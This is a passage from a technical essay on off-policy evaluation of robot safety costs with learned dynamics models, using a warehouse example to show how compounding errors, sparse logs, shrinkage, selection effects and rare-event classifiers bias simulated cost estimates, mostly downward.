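Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no general bound from the same assumptions can be lower. In a warehouse version, a robot stalls in front of a fire exit and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, forever, but the model gives it a 1 percent chance per step of rolling clear. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true cost is 100 and the simulated cost is 50.25.

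Ordinary problems produce much smaller errors than this one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) fitted a small engine-replacement model to simulated data and compared the error in its optimal value with the classic bound. With 25 samples for each state-action pair, the average error was 0.50 and the bound was 14.0. With 5,000 samples, they were 0.036 and 1.02. The bound fell at about the same rate as the error but stayed about 28 times as large, so it predicted the relative benefit of more data but was a poor estimate of the error's size.

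A bound that uses the average one-step error instead of the worst case is smaller but harder to evaluate. *Memphis* (2026), which describes a simulated task for AI agents based on an agent's attempt in the real world, weights each one-step error by how often the agent reaches the situation where it occurs. It does not estimate the one-step errors, so it gives no numerical guarantee on a score. It uses the bound to sort errors into those caused by a simulator that departs from the facts it was given, by too few observations of a situation, and by situations nobody had observed.

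A log lets us directly measure only the model's average error under the logging policy. In the warehouse, a model might misplace 0.1 percent of the probability on average over the log, with all of the error on the walkway. Only 5 percent of the logged deliveries use the walkway, so the error there is 2 percent. The candidate uses the walkway for 90 percent of its deliveries, so its average error is 1.8 percent. That is 18 times the logged average, which matches the coverage ratio from the first section.

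Luo and colleagues give a version of the bound that accounts for this shift by adding a term based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that term alone exceeds the maximum cost once the divergence passes about 0.00001. Any candidate different enough to need an evaluation would have a much larger divergence.

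### Small position errors

L1 distance takes no account of how far apart two states are. If the robot will certainly stop at one point and the model puts it 1 cm away, the model has misplaced all of the probability. A separate line of analysis measures the error as a distance, using the Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much a gap between two states can grow in one step. If the model adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ per step, then the gap $e_t$ satisfies $e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \epsilon$, and after $n$ steps

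$$e_n \le \epsilon \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} L^i$$

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves this for random environments as well, using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. It also shows that $L$ can be the smaller of the model's and the real environment's Lipschitz constants. The table gives the largest possible position error, in metres, for a model that is off by at most 1 cm per step.

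| Lipschitz constant | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

The last figure is larger than any warehouse, so the bound is no longer useful at that point. When the constant is below 1, old errors fade faster than new ones arrive, but above 1 the earliest errors dominate. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) states that constants above 1 are usual for chaotic systems and for robots that handle objects, where a slight difference at contact sends objects in different directions.

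Getting from position errors to cost errors takes a further assumption, that the cost changes smoothly with the state. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, bound the error in the total with one term for the learned reward and another for the dynamics:

$$|J_c - \hat J_c| \le \frac{\epsilon_c}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_c(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\epsilon$$

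Here a cost replaces their reward. $L_c$ limits how fast the cost changes with the state, and $L_\pi$ limits how sharply the policy changes its action. The bound applies only if $\gamma L(1+L_\pi)$ is below 1. It held on all 525 small deterministic problems they tested. The bound was about 65 times too high in the median case, but almost exact in a few.

A collision cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when the robot touches a rack breaks the smoothness assumption. It has no finite $L_c$, because two positions can be arbitrarily close together and still have costs that differ by 1. A near-miss cost that rises linearly from 0 at half a metre to 1 at contact has an $L_c$ of 2 per metre. An evaluator who wants this kind of guarantee has to choose a cost that changes gradually like this.

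### Which error the training reduces

In theory, error accumulation should not make learned models worse than competing methods. Jiang points out that almost every method that learns from single transitions, including model-free ones, has an error that grows at least linearly with the horizon. Jiang suggests that learned models nevertheless have a bad reputation because many of them are trained on the wrong one-step error.

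The simulation lemma requires a small L1 error. Maximum-likelihood training can achieve this if the model family contains the true dynamics and there are enough data, because it reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the L1 error in terms of that divergence. Much of deep reinforcement learning instead trains a model to predict a single next state and penalizes its squared distance from the recorded one. A model that is always 1 cm off has a squared error of only 0.0001 square metres but the largest possible L1 error. As evidence of the problem, Jiang cites Talvitie's 2017 experiments, in which models trained on raw pixels generated images that the real system could never produce. This criticism applies less to the probabilistic models of the previous section, which are trained by maximum likelihood.

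Squared error is adequate when the model's cost-to-go is smooth. If a 1 cm shift changes the cost-to-go by at most a small amount everywhere, a small squared error means a small term in the identity. Classical linear control problems have this property, and Jiang suggests that smoothness also explains why such models sometimes work in harder settings. For collisions, the condition fails in the places that determine the cost, because a 1 cm shift next to a rack can turn a clean pass into a scrape.

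Training a model on longer rollouts doesn't necessarily make its predictions more accurate. A common loss replays the recorded actions through the model for many steps and compares the predicted rewards with the recorded ones. Jiang shows that in a stochastic environment, a wrong model can get a lower loss than the true one, even with unlimited data.

A version of the counterexample can occur in the warehouse. A worker at a junction moves left or right with equal probability, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 if it takes the same side. In the log, the robot chooses its side at random. The true model, which samples the worker's side afresh, has an expected squared error of 1/2. A model that keeps the worker in the middle and predicts a cost of 0.5 for either side has an error of 1/4, so minimizing the loss selects it over the true model. The selected model predicts a cost of 0.5 for a candidate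 policy that watches the worker and goes the other way, though this policy never collides. It also predicts 0.5 for a candidate that always follows the worker, whose true cost is 1.

### Policies that react to the simulated state

The Lipschitz sum applies to a fixed list of actions, but a policy chooses each action after seeing the latest state. Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* that this difference explains why long rollouts often work in practice.

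They tested it on the cart-pole task, in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The log had 20,000 transitions from a random policy, under which the pole fell after 22 steps on average. The model had four small networks, one for each state variable. They saved versions of it after 1, 10 and 100 passes through the data, and after full training. When they replayed a fixed action sequence, every version drifted away from the true trajectory within a few hundred steps. When a policy reacted to the simulated state, every version except the one trained for a single pass stayed close to the true trajectory.

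They then estimated the policy's value from rollouts of 1,000 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$. The root-mean-square error was 3.9, compared with 26.1 for fitted Q-evaluation, and the correlations with the true returns were 0.99 and 0.70, respectively. When they trained a network of the same size as the Q-network on the rollout estimates, its error was 6.4, so network size alone does not explain the larger error of fitted Q-evaluation.

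Feedback from the policy can limit how far prediction errors grow. Suppose the robot's distance from the centre of its lane grows by 10 percent per step if nobody corrects it, so $L = 1.1$, and the policy steers back by 30 percent of the distance at each step. The drift and the correction together multiply any gap between the predicted and true positions by 0.8 per step, so a model error of 1 cm per step can never add up to more than 5 cm. The bound of Timor and colleagues does not capture this, because it uses only the size of the policy's reaction and not its direction. Its growth factor is $1.1 \times 1.3 = 1.43$, which allows a position error of more than 1,000 kilometres after 50 steps. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids the problem by using one constant for the policy and model together.

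The cart-pole result only partly carries over to safety costs. The reward in that experiment fell smoothly as the cart and pole moved off centre, and Jiang also expects squared-error models to do well when the reward is smooth, but a collision count is not. Feedback also cancels errors only if the policy steers back towards familiar states, and only in the things it controls. The robot can correct its own position, but it can't control the workers around it. A candidate that brakes late or swerves may amplify errors, so the estimate is likely to be least reliable for the candidates an operator most needs to catch.

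### Predicting several steps at once

According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), most methods that train a policy inside a model limit rollouts to between 1 and 20 steps and use a learned value function to estimate the return from the rest of the episode. An evaluator who used such short rollouts to count the collisions in a 100-step delivery would need a similar value estimate for the remaining steps, which is the kind of estimate that rollouts were supposed to replace.

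Another way to limit compounding is to make fewer predictions from predicted states. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) trained a separate function for each number of steps ahead, so that every prediction starts from the same real state. Predicting five steps directly is harder to learn than predicting one, and *Beyond Myopic World Models* describes this approach as moving the difficulty rather than eliminating it. Direct prediction has the better guarantee only if its error is below the Lipschitz sum. With a one-step error of 1 cm, the five-step error has to be under 6.1 cm when $L = 1.1$ and under 4.1 cm when $L = 0.9$.

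In some newer systems, the policy commits to a chunk of actions at a time, which the model processes in one call. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) reaches rollouts of over 100 steps this way, and Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, predict a chunk of future states in a single pass. These designs suit training a new policy but not evaluating an existing one that picks each action from the latest state.

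ADM-v2, the any-step model of Lin and colleagues, can evaluate a policy that chooses each action from the current state. One network encodes a starting state as a hidden vector. A recurrent unit updates the vector with each action, and a decoder turns it into a Gaussian prediction of the state and reward at that step. The candidate policy chooses its next action from the decoded state, but the model continues from the hidden vector, so it does not take its own predicted state as input. After at most $m$ steps, it encodes a predicted state and starts again. With $m = 5$, a 1,000-step rollout re-encodes a prediction about 200 times, compared with about 1,000 times for a one-step model. The simulator runs $m$ staggered copies of this process and picks one copy's prediction at random at each step. On one dataset, the disagreement between copies had a correlation of 0.93 with the model's actual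 error, while the disagreement within an ordinary ensemble had a correlation of 0.58.

The design has a weakness when the environment is random. Within a stretch of $m$ steps, the state drawn at one step affects the next prediction only through the policy's action. If a worker may or may not step into the aisle, the simulator could draw the worker in the aisle at one step and behind the rack at the next. *Towards a Simple Approach to Multi-step Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly notes that its method of predicting from action sequences is exact only in deterministic settings. The benchmark tasks for ADM-v2 have deterministic physics, so its results do not test this weakness.

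Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error in a policy's return:

$$|J - \hat J| \le \frac{2\gamma r_{\max}\,\delta_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)} + \frac{2\gamma r_{\max}\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest prediction error over 1 to $m$ steps, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest difference between the candidate and logging policies in any state. Both $\delta_{\max}$ and $\epsilon_\pi$ are total variation distances, or half the L1 distance. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $m = 5$, the bound is tighter than the one-step version as long as $\delta_{\max}$ is less than 4.9 times the one-step error. For a suitable $m$, the measured errors met this condition on almost all of 12 datasets. The terms with $\epsilon_\pi$ do not depend on $m$. They exceed the largest possible total once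 the policies differ by about half a percent in some state, and the warehouse candidate differs from the logging policy by 85 percent in its choice of route.

To measure errors over full episodes, Lin and colleagues replayed 100 held-out action sequences in each model for up to 1,000 steps. ADM-v2 had a lower error than four other learned models in most cases, and its error did not diverge by the end of the episode. Replaying fixed actions is harder than rolling out a policy that reacts to the state, but these sequences came from the logging policy, so the test did not cover states that only a candidate policy would reach.

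The evaluation on 15 DOPE tasks did use candidate policies, on three simulated robots with five kinds of log each. These are the averages:

| Estimator | Normalized absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM-v2 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Original any-step model | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Recurrent model fed its own predictions | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| One-step ensemble | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
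| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Importance sampling | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The recurrent model uses the same kind of recurrent unit as ADM-v2 but feeds each predicted state back in as its next input, so the comparison suggests that avoiding this feedback accounts for much of the gain. The figures for the two model-free methods come from the 2021 benchmark.

Two results that matter for a cost budget don't show up in the averages. For a two-legged walker with logs from an expert policy only, ADM-v2 had a rank correlation of 0.15 and a regret of 0.44, while fitted Q-evaluation had a regret of 0.06. For a one-legged hopper with logs from a moderately skilled policy, ADM-v2 had a rank correlation of 0.89, but its average error was 0.58 of the gap between the best and worst policies. If its cost estimates behaved the same way, an operator could use them to choose between two candidates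 but not to tell whether either one meets the budget.

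## Why cost is understated where data are sparse

The error identity allows a model's errors to raise or lower the simulated safety cost, but the way logs are collected tends to lower it. Drivers, nurses and older versions of the software all act to avoid accidents, so a log contains the least data on situations where accidents happen. A fitted model still makes predictions for those situations, based on nearby safe states or the average of the whole log.

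Dangerous events can be very rare in driving logs. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026), hazardous scenes selected from 6.4 million miles of driving, such as a swerve around an out-of-control motorcycle, made up 0.03 percent of the data. *RCG* (2025), which uses real crash records to build dangerous training scenarios for self-driving cars, notes that even projects that search the logs for risky scenes find few truly critical ones. A survey, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), reports that standard benchmarks also often under-sample the main risks. A model can therefore score well on them and still fail in a near-collision.

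### A shortcut with 50 logged uses

Suppose the warehouse has a shortcut, and robots that take it have an accident 2 percent of the time. The logging policy took it 50 times, and the candidate policy would take it routinely. The simplest estimate of the accident rate is the number of logged accidents divided by 50. Averaged over all the logs the warehouse might have produced, this estimate is exactly 2 percent.

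An estimate from a single log can still be wrong. The chance that 50 uses pass without an accident is $0.98^{50}$, or 36 percent, and a model that copies the counts in such a log gives the shortcut an accident probability of zero. Another 37 percent of logs contain one accident and give the correct estimate of 2 percent, and the rest give 4 percent or more. With only 25 uses, 60 percent of logs would contain no accident. The average over logs is correct because a minority of them overstate the hazard by a factor of two or more, but that does not help an operator who has only one log.

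Most fitted models do not rely on raw counts for a place with so little data. They pull the estimate towards what is typical elsewhere, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose the accident rate across the whole log is 0.1 percent, and the model gives this base rate the weight of 200 observations. If the log contains $k$ accidents on the shortcut, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{k + 200 \times 0.001}{50 + 200}$$

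Since $k$ averages 1, the estimate averages 0.48 percent, about a quarter of the true hazard. It reaches 2 percent only if the log contains at least five accidents, which happens in about 3 logs out of 1,000. Over 100 uses, the true chance of at least one accident is 87 percent, compared with about 38 percent in a simulator with a hazard of 0.48 percent. If the warehouse accepted hazards up to 1 percent, it would wrongly approve the shortcut in 36 percent of logs using raw counts and in 92 percent using the shrunken estimate.

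The pull weakens as data accumulate, but slowly:

| Logged uses | Logs with no accident | Average shrunken estimate | Simulated chance of an accident in 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 0.48% | 38% |
| 200 | 2% | 1.05% | 65% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 1.68% | 82% |
| 5,000 | almost none | 1.93% | 86% |

A developer who tunes the model for accuracy in the ordinary way will choose shrinkage, even though it understates the hazard. At a typical place with a hazard of 0.1 percent and 50 logged uses, shrinkage cuts the root-mean-square error by 80 percent. Even on the shortcut, it lowers that error from 2.0 to 1.6 percentage points because the estimate varies much less from log to log.

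The same thing happens in models with no explicit base rate. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) argue that regularization, the penalties and averaging that keep a model from fitting noise, pushes estimates towards zero where data are thin. In their example, an outcome depends on one personal characteristic in the same way in two cities, but almost every record comes from one of them. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, splits the effect equally between a term for both cities and a term for the city with most of the records. The model therefore predicts the full effect in that city but only half of it in the other.

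Refitting the model to fresh samples does not expose the mistake, because the new models make nearly the same one. A held-out test does not expose it either, because so few of its records come from the rare city. Since the quantity is a cost, the pull towards zero makes a dangerous place look safer, whereas for a benefit it would at least be cautious.

Some of the underestimate can arise without deliberate regularization. King and Zeng (2001) warn in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that logistic regression, a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes, can sharply underestimate the probability of events that are dozens to thousands of times rarer than non-events.

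Sparse data alone make the cost estimate noisy but leave it right on average. Shrinkage, extrapolation from safe data, and selection in the logs each make it too low on average.

### Extrapolating from safe data

Suppose a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$. The evaluator fits a straight line to stopping distances logged at speeds from 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second, and the line is accurate to within 9 cm over that range. The candidate policy drives at 3 metres per second, where the line predicts a stopping distance of about 2.5 metres but the robot actually needs 4.5. If a worker is standing 3 metres ahead, the simulation misses the collision. More data at the logged speeds would not correct this error.

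Neural networks are more flexible than a straight line, but they also behave in typical ways far from their data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight image and text datasets. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms came to dominate the output. For a classifier, that constant is the frequency of each label in the training data. A collision predictor that behaved this way, trained on a log with a 0.1 percent collision rate, would predict roughly 0.1 percent for any place unlike those in the log. There are exceptions, such as inputs deliberately altered to fool the network, and the tests did not include dynamics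 models.

Cost can also be understated when the logging policy always takes the same action in a given situation, because the log then contains no evidence of what a different action would have done. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under this condition, a predictor that ignores the action can fit the recorded outcomes exactly as well as one that uses it. Suppose the logging policy always brakes when a worker is within 2 metres. The model can fit the log perfectly by predicting that robots near workers slow down, whatever the command. A candidate policy that keeps its speed would then slow down in the rollout and pass the worker safely. The proof shows only that this mistake is consistent with the log, and a trained network may still avoid it by learning from related situations what braking does. In a *MiraBench* (2026) test, however, a video model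 generated a video of a robot lifting a milk carton although the instruction specified a failed lift.

The model's internal state can also omit hazards. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a hypothetical robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the model's state no longer includes the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path. The survey warns that models trained to predict only what a task needs may omit facts that matter for safety. Facts that rarely affect the task contribute little to the training loss, so training does little to make the model retain them.

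One remedy is to fit the model with priority given to the parts of the log where the recorded actions match the candidate's. Liu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) propose such a method in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. They point out that a maximum-likelihood model fitted without regard to the difference between the policies may miss the candidate's true value even with unlimited data, as the braking model does. Their method had substantially lower error than earlier model-based and importance-sampling estimators on a classic benchmark task, and it improved results in a simulator of HIV treatment. It needs some matching actions in the log, so it could not help with a speed that no robot ever drove. It also assumes, as most such methods do, that nothing outside the recorded state influenced the logged actions.

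### Selection in the logs

Logs often break that assumption, because people choose when to take risks. Suppose the area behind the packing benches is empty half the time. The shortcut's hazard is 0.2 percent when the area is empty and 3.8 percent when people are working there, which averages to the true 2 percent. Human drivers glance over and take the shortcut only when the area is empty, but the recorded state doesn't include whether anyone is there. The hazard estimated from the log would then be 0.2 percent, even after 50,000 uses. A candidate policy that cannot see behind the benches would face the full 2 percent. Recording whether people were present would fix only part of the problem, since the log would still have no uses of the shortcut at busy times.

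Logs can also understate cost when people step in to prevent accidents. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* describes robot data collection in which someone stops the process whenever the robot is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state is safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. Suppose 100 of 1,000 fast approaches to a rack would end in a collision, and a supervisor prevents 90 of them. The log contains 10 collisions, a rate of 1 percent. That rate is right if the candidate policy will run under the same supervision, but the right rate is 10 percent if it will run alone. An evaluator can reduce this error by counting every emergency stop as a collision, which gives 10 percent here but somewhat overstates the rate if the supervisor sometimes stops a robot that was in no danger.

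### Hazards that rollouts never reach

In a long simulation, a hazard estimate that is too low at one step also distorts the costs counted at later steps. If the model understates the chance of entering a dangerous area, the policy spends too little simulated time there, and the costs inside the area add little to the estimated total.

Suppose the candidate takes a corner so fast that it slides into the forklift bay on 20 percent of deliveries, and 30 percent of those slides end in a collision. The expected cost is 0.06 per delivery, above the budget of 0.05. The model, fitted to a log of slower robots, halves these rates to 10 and 15 percent, so its estimate is 0.015, a quarter of the true cost. If a collision also required a third event, such as a forklift driver failing to notice the robot, and the model halved that chance too, the estimate would be an eighth of the true cost. A model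 can therefore understate the cost most for accidents that need several unlikely steps. If the model never predicted a slide, its estimate would include no cost from these collisions, even if its collision rate for the bay were exactly right.

Looking through the rollouts for unfamiliar states does not reveal the problem either, because the simulated robots stay in familiar places. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) bounds the gap between true and simulated cost by summing the model's transition errors over the states that the model itself visits. In the example, the error that matters occurs at the corner, where the simulated robot slides half as often as the real one. The evaluator should therefore check whether any robot in the log took that corner at the candidate's speed.

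### Conditions that reverse the error

Shrinkage lowers an estimate only if the base rate is below the local hazard. Suppose the log came from robots still in training, which had accidents on 5 percent of their trips. With the same weight of 200 observations, the shortcut's estimate would average 4.4 percent, more than twice its true hazard. Shrinkage also overstates the cost of a cautious candidate that replaces a reckless logging policy. The candidate spends its time in calm states that the log barely covers, and the model pulls its estimates for those states toward the log's higher average hazard.

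Logs can also contain too many failures because of how the operator stores them. A warehouse might keep every collision recording and delete nine out of ten uneventful trips to save space. A hazard of 2 percent would then appear as 17 percent. An evaluator who knows the deletion rule can correct this exactly by counting each remaining uneventful trip ten times.

Xu and colleagues observed a shift of this kind in a robot model that scores how likely an action sequence is to succeed, with higher values for likelier success. When they added 140 recorded failures of the robot's own policy to the training data, the average value for failing sequences fell from 0.594 to 0.545. The average for successful sequences also fell, from 0.597 to 0.559, so the model was barely better at telling the two apart. When they labelled 580 successful sequences as failures, the value for successful sequences dropped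 to 0.147. An evaluator would make the same labelling error by counting every emergency stop as a collision when most of the stops were needless.

Compounding error can also produce simulated accidents that would not happen in reality. Suppose a worker stands still at a bench, 30 cm from the robot's path, and the model adds a random sideways error of 2 cm to the worker's position at each step. After 100 steps the error has a standard deviation of 20 cm, and in about 7 percent of rollouts the simulated worker is in the path.

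Whether impossible states raise or lower the estimate depends on how the simulator assigns the cost. Under a geometric rule, such as a cost of 1 whenever two outlines overlap, a worker who drifts into the path counts as a collision. A collision predictor learned from a mostly safe log may instead give the same scene a low probability, because the scene resembles nothing in the training data.

Deliberately steering a simulator towards danger can also make it overstate risk. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards unsafe outcomes to test robot policies. With a term that kept the generated futures plausible, the lowest safety scores closely matched the worst that could happen in the real system. Without that term, the scores were implausibly low, so the simulator overstated the risk. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* similarly warns that adding artificial hazards to the training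 data can distort the predicted probabilities unless the hazards are filtered and the result is tested.

### Evidence from constrained reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence that models and value functions understate cost comes from research on training policies under a cost budget. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* removed every unsafe record from the logs of 17 simulated tasks and trained policies on the rest. Policies trained only to imitate these accident-free logs exceeded the cost limit in the simulator on all 17 tasks. Three established methods for safe offline learning did little better, because they treated everything in a safe log as equally safe.

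The paper's remedy starts from a written description of the hazard. A language model turns the description into a cost function that also charges for states close to the hazard, and checks against 100 unsafe records help refine it. Rollouts in a learned dynamics model then generate the missing accidents. The table shows results with and without this addition, on a scale where a cost of 1 is the limit:

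| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 6.99 | 0.38 |
| LSPC with generated accidents | 8 of 17 | 1.44 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 4.96 | 0.38 |
| CAPS with generated accidents | 12 of 17 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with generated accidents | 15 of 17 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

The gain in safety reduced the reward by at least half. This gain also depended on short rollouts, because longer ones made the policies less safe on navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn. Like other results from this benchmark, these are the true costs of trained policies, so they are only indirect evidence about estimates. But they show that training on a log without accidents can produce policies that cause many accidents.

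Other methods raise the simulated cost wherever data are thin. Ma and colleagues add a penalty to the cost of each state and action, and prove that if the penalty is large enough, a policy that meets the budget in the model also meets it in reality. The penalty needed for this guarantee is far too cautious for practical use. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 95 percent confidence, the penalty for a state-action pair visited 50 times is about 5.8 per step, when a collision costs 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 17 million visits. In practice they use $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits, and adjust $\kappa$ after each real episode according to whether the policy went over the budget. Training with both the penalty and this adjustment caused fewer unsafe episodes than training with parts of the method removed.

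*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) likewise adds an uncertainty penalty to the cost, because finding the worst model that fits the data is intractable. Its method switches to a known safe policy early enough to stay within the budget. Both methods learn from real episodes as they go. An evaluator who works only from a log has no such feedback and must choose the size of the penalty by judgment.

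Learned value functions understate cost for a separate reason, and results about them do not necessarily apply to rollouts. Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates of two standard algorithms with true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found the estimates consistently too low during training. They attribute this to the algorithms picking the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose five actions all have a true cost of 0.05, and each estimate has an independent, unbiased error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest estimate averages about 0.027. The algorithm uses this estimate as the cost of the next state, so the error spreads to earlier states.

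Searching for the lowest estimated cost can understate the true cost even where data are plentiful, as long as the estimates are noisy. This doesn't happen when an evaluator rolls out a fixed candidate policy, because the policy chooses the actions and the procedure doesn't search for the lowest cost. The problem returns if someone picked or trained the candidate using the same model, which a later section covers. The remedies differ too. Gao and colleagues add an extra cost to states that resemble previously visited unsafe ones, which requires a record of unsafe states that a log without accidents doesn't contain.

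## Learning rare violation and termination signals

A simulated safety cost depends on the predicted states and on two other signals, whether a violation happened at a step and whether the episode ended there. Errors in either signal distort the estimate even when every predicted state is right.

### Known rules and learned labels

When the cost is a known function of the state, such as the half-metre rule for near misses, the evaluator applies it directly to the predicted positions. Other costs, such as crashes, alarms or deaths, exist only as labels in the log. If nobody can write down the exact conditions that cause such an event, the evaluator has to train a model to predict it.

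A known rule can still miss violations if the log records the state too rarely. A robot moving at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres between records half a second apart, so it can brush past a person without any recorded position being within half a metre. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* describes a similar problem in a simulated walking task with a speed limit. The log records only the speed at the end of each step, but the robot can go faster partway through. A rule that flagged every recorded speed above 95 percent of the limit caught only 98 of 100 known violations, and the final version flagged every recorded speed above 85 percent.

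### Training a classifier head

To learn a cost from labels, the evaluator usually trains a classifier head, a small network that takes in the state and action, and often the next state, and returns a probability $p$ that a violation occurs. Training minimizes the cross-entropy over the logged transitions:

$$\ell = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if transition $i$ was a violation and 0 otherwise. The loss is lowest when each $p_i$ equals the true probability, so a flexible network with unlimited data would learn the true probabilities.

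If violations make up 0.1 percent of transitions, a log of 100,000 transitions has only 100 examples. A violation-prediction head that ignores its input and always returns 0.1 percent has an average loss of about 0.008, compared with 0.69 for one that always returns one half. Learning to recognize violations can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.008 per transition, which is tiny compared with the loss for predicting the next state. The head may have even less influence if it shares a network with the dynamics model. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained models of 26 Atari games and multiplied the loss for the combined reward and termination signal by 0.00001. In the policy-training experiments, Kim used separate reward and termination classifiers.

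Even a well-trained head can produce no simulated violations if the simulator applies a cutoff to its predicted probabilities. Suppose a fast turn on a wet floor sets off a robot's tilt alarm one time in five, and the head correctly gives each such turn a probability of 0.2. A simulator that counts an alarm only when the probability exceeds 0.5 would never count one. The simulator should instead draw the alarm at random with the predicted probability, or add the probability itself to the total cost.

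Rare events also carry little information about their causes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies episodes that an outside observer can stop, as when a passenger takes over from a self-driving car. It models the chance of a stop as a logistic function of hidden costs that build up over the episode. Tennenholtz and colleagues estimate these costs from the recorded stops with cross-entropy, and they prove a bound on the error in each cost that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. The number of visits needed for a given accuracy also grows with a factor that is 4 when the chance of a stop stays near one half, but about 1,000 when it can fall to 0.1 percent. A termination head that receives only the current state would fit such data badly, because the chance of a stop also depends on earlier costs. They therefore add the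 accumulated cost to the state.

### When matching totals hide an error

Suppose each tilt alarm costs 1, and the alarm sounds on 0.1 percent of the steps in the log. The simulator counts an alarm whenever the head's probability passes some cut-off. On held-out data, this catches 60 percent of the real alarms, a figure known as the recall, and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the other steps. If $v$ is the true alarm rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the predicted rate is

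$$\hat v = r v + f(1-v)$$

This gives 0.11 percent for the log, close to the recorded 0.10 percent, so an evaluator who compares the totals would conclude that the head works. But if the candidate policy takes corners faster and sets off the alarm on 1 percent of steps, the same head predicts only 0.65 percent. The candidate would then pass under a budget of 0.8 alarms per 100-step delivery, although it causes one alarm per delivery.

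| True alarm rate | Predicted alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.056% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0.65% |
| 5% | 3.0% |

The totals match on the log only because the false alarms there happen to offset the missed ones. As the true rate rises, missed alarms increase while false alarms stay about the same. This head therefore overstates the cost of any policy with an alarm rate below about 0.125 percent and understates the cost of riskier ones.

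If the recall and false-alarm rate are the same for the candidate as for the log, the evaluator can solve the formula for $v$:

$$v = \frac{\hat v - f}{r - f}$$

This turns 0.65 percent back into 1 percent. The correction is only as accurate as the measured recall, which is estimated from few examples. If the held-out data contain 20 alarms and the head catches 12, a 95 percent interval for the recall is about 39 to 78 percent, so the corrected rate could be from 0.8 to 1.6 percent.

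Adding up probabilities avoids the cut-off but not the underlying problem. In the log, 55 percent of the steps that the head flags are real alarms, compared with 0.04 percent of the rest. Suppose the head returns exactly these two probabilities, which makes it perfectly calibrated on the log. If the recall and false-alarm rate carry over to the candidate, 92 percent of the candidate's flagged steps would be real alarms, but the head would still give each a probability of 55 percent. The estimated alarm rate would then be only 0.39 percent instead of the correct 1 percent. This could happen if the candidate carried heavier loads and the state did not include the weight. If the candidate's extra alarms came only from making more of the turns that the head already flags, adding probabilities would give the correct 1 percent, and counting flags would give 1.8 percent. The log alone may not show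 which case applies.

### Weights, cut-offs and trees

A common remedy for rare events is to give them more weight in the loss. This helps the head find them, but it also inflates the probabilities. If each violation counts $w$ times, a head that fits the weighted data perfectly returns

$$p_w = \frac{w p}{w p + 1 - p}$$

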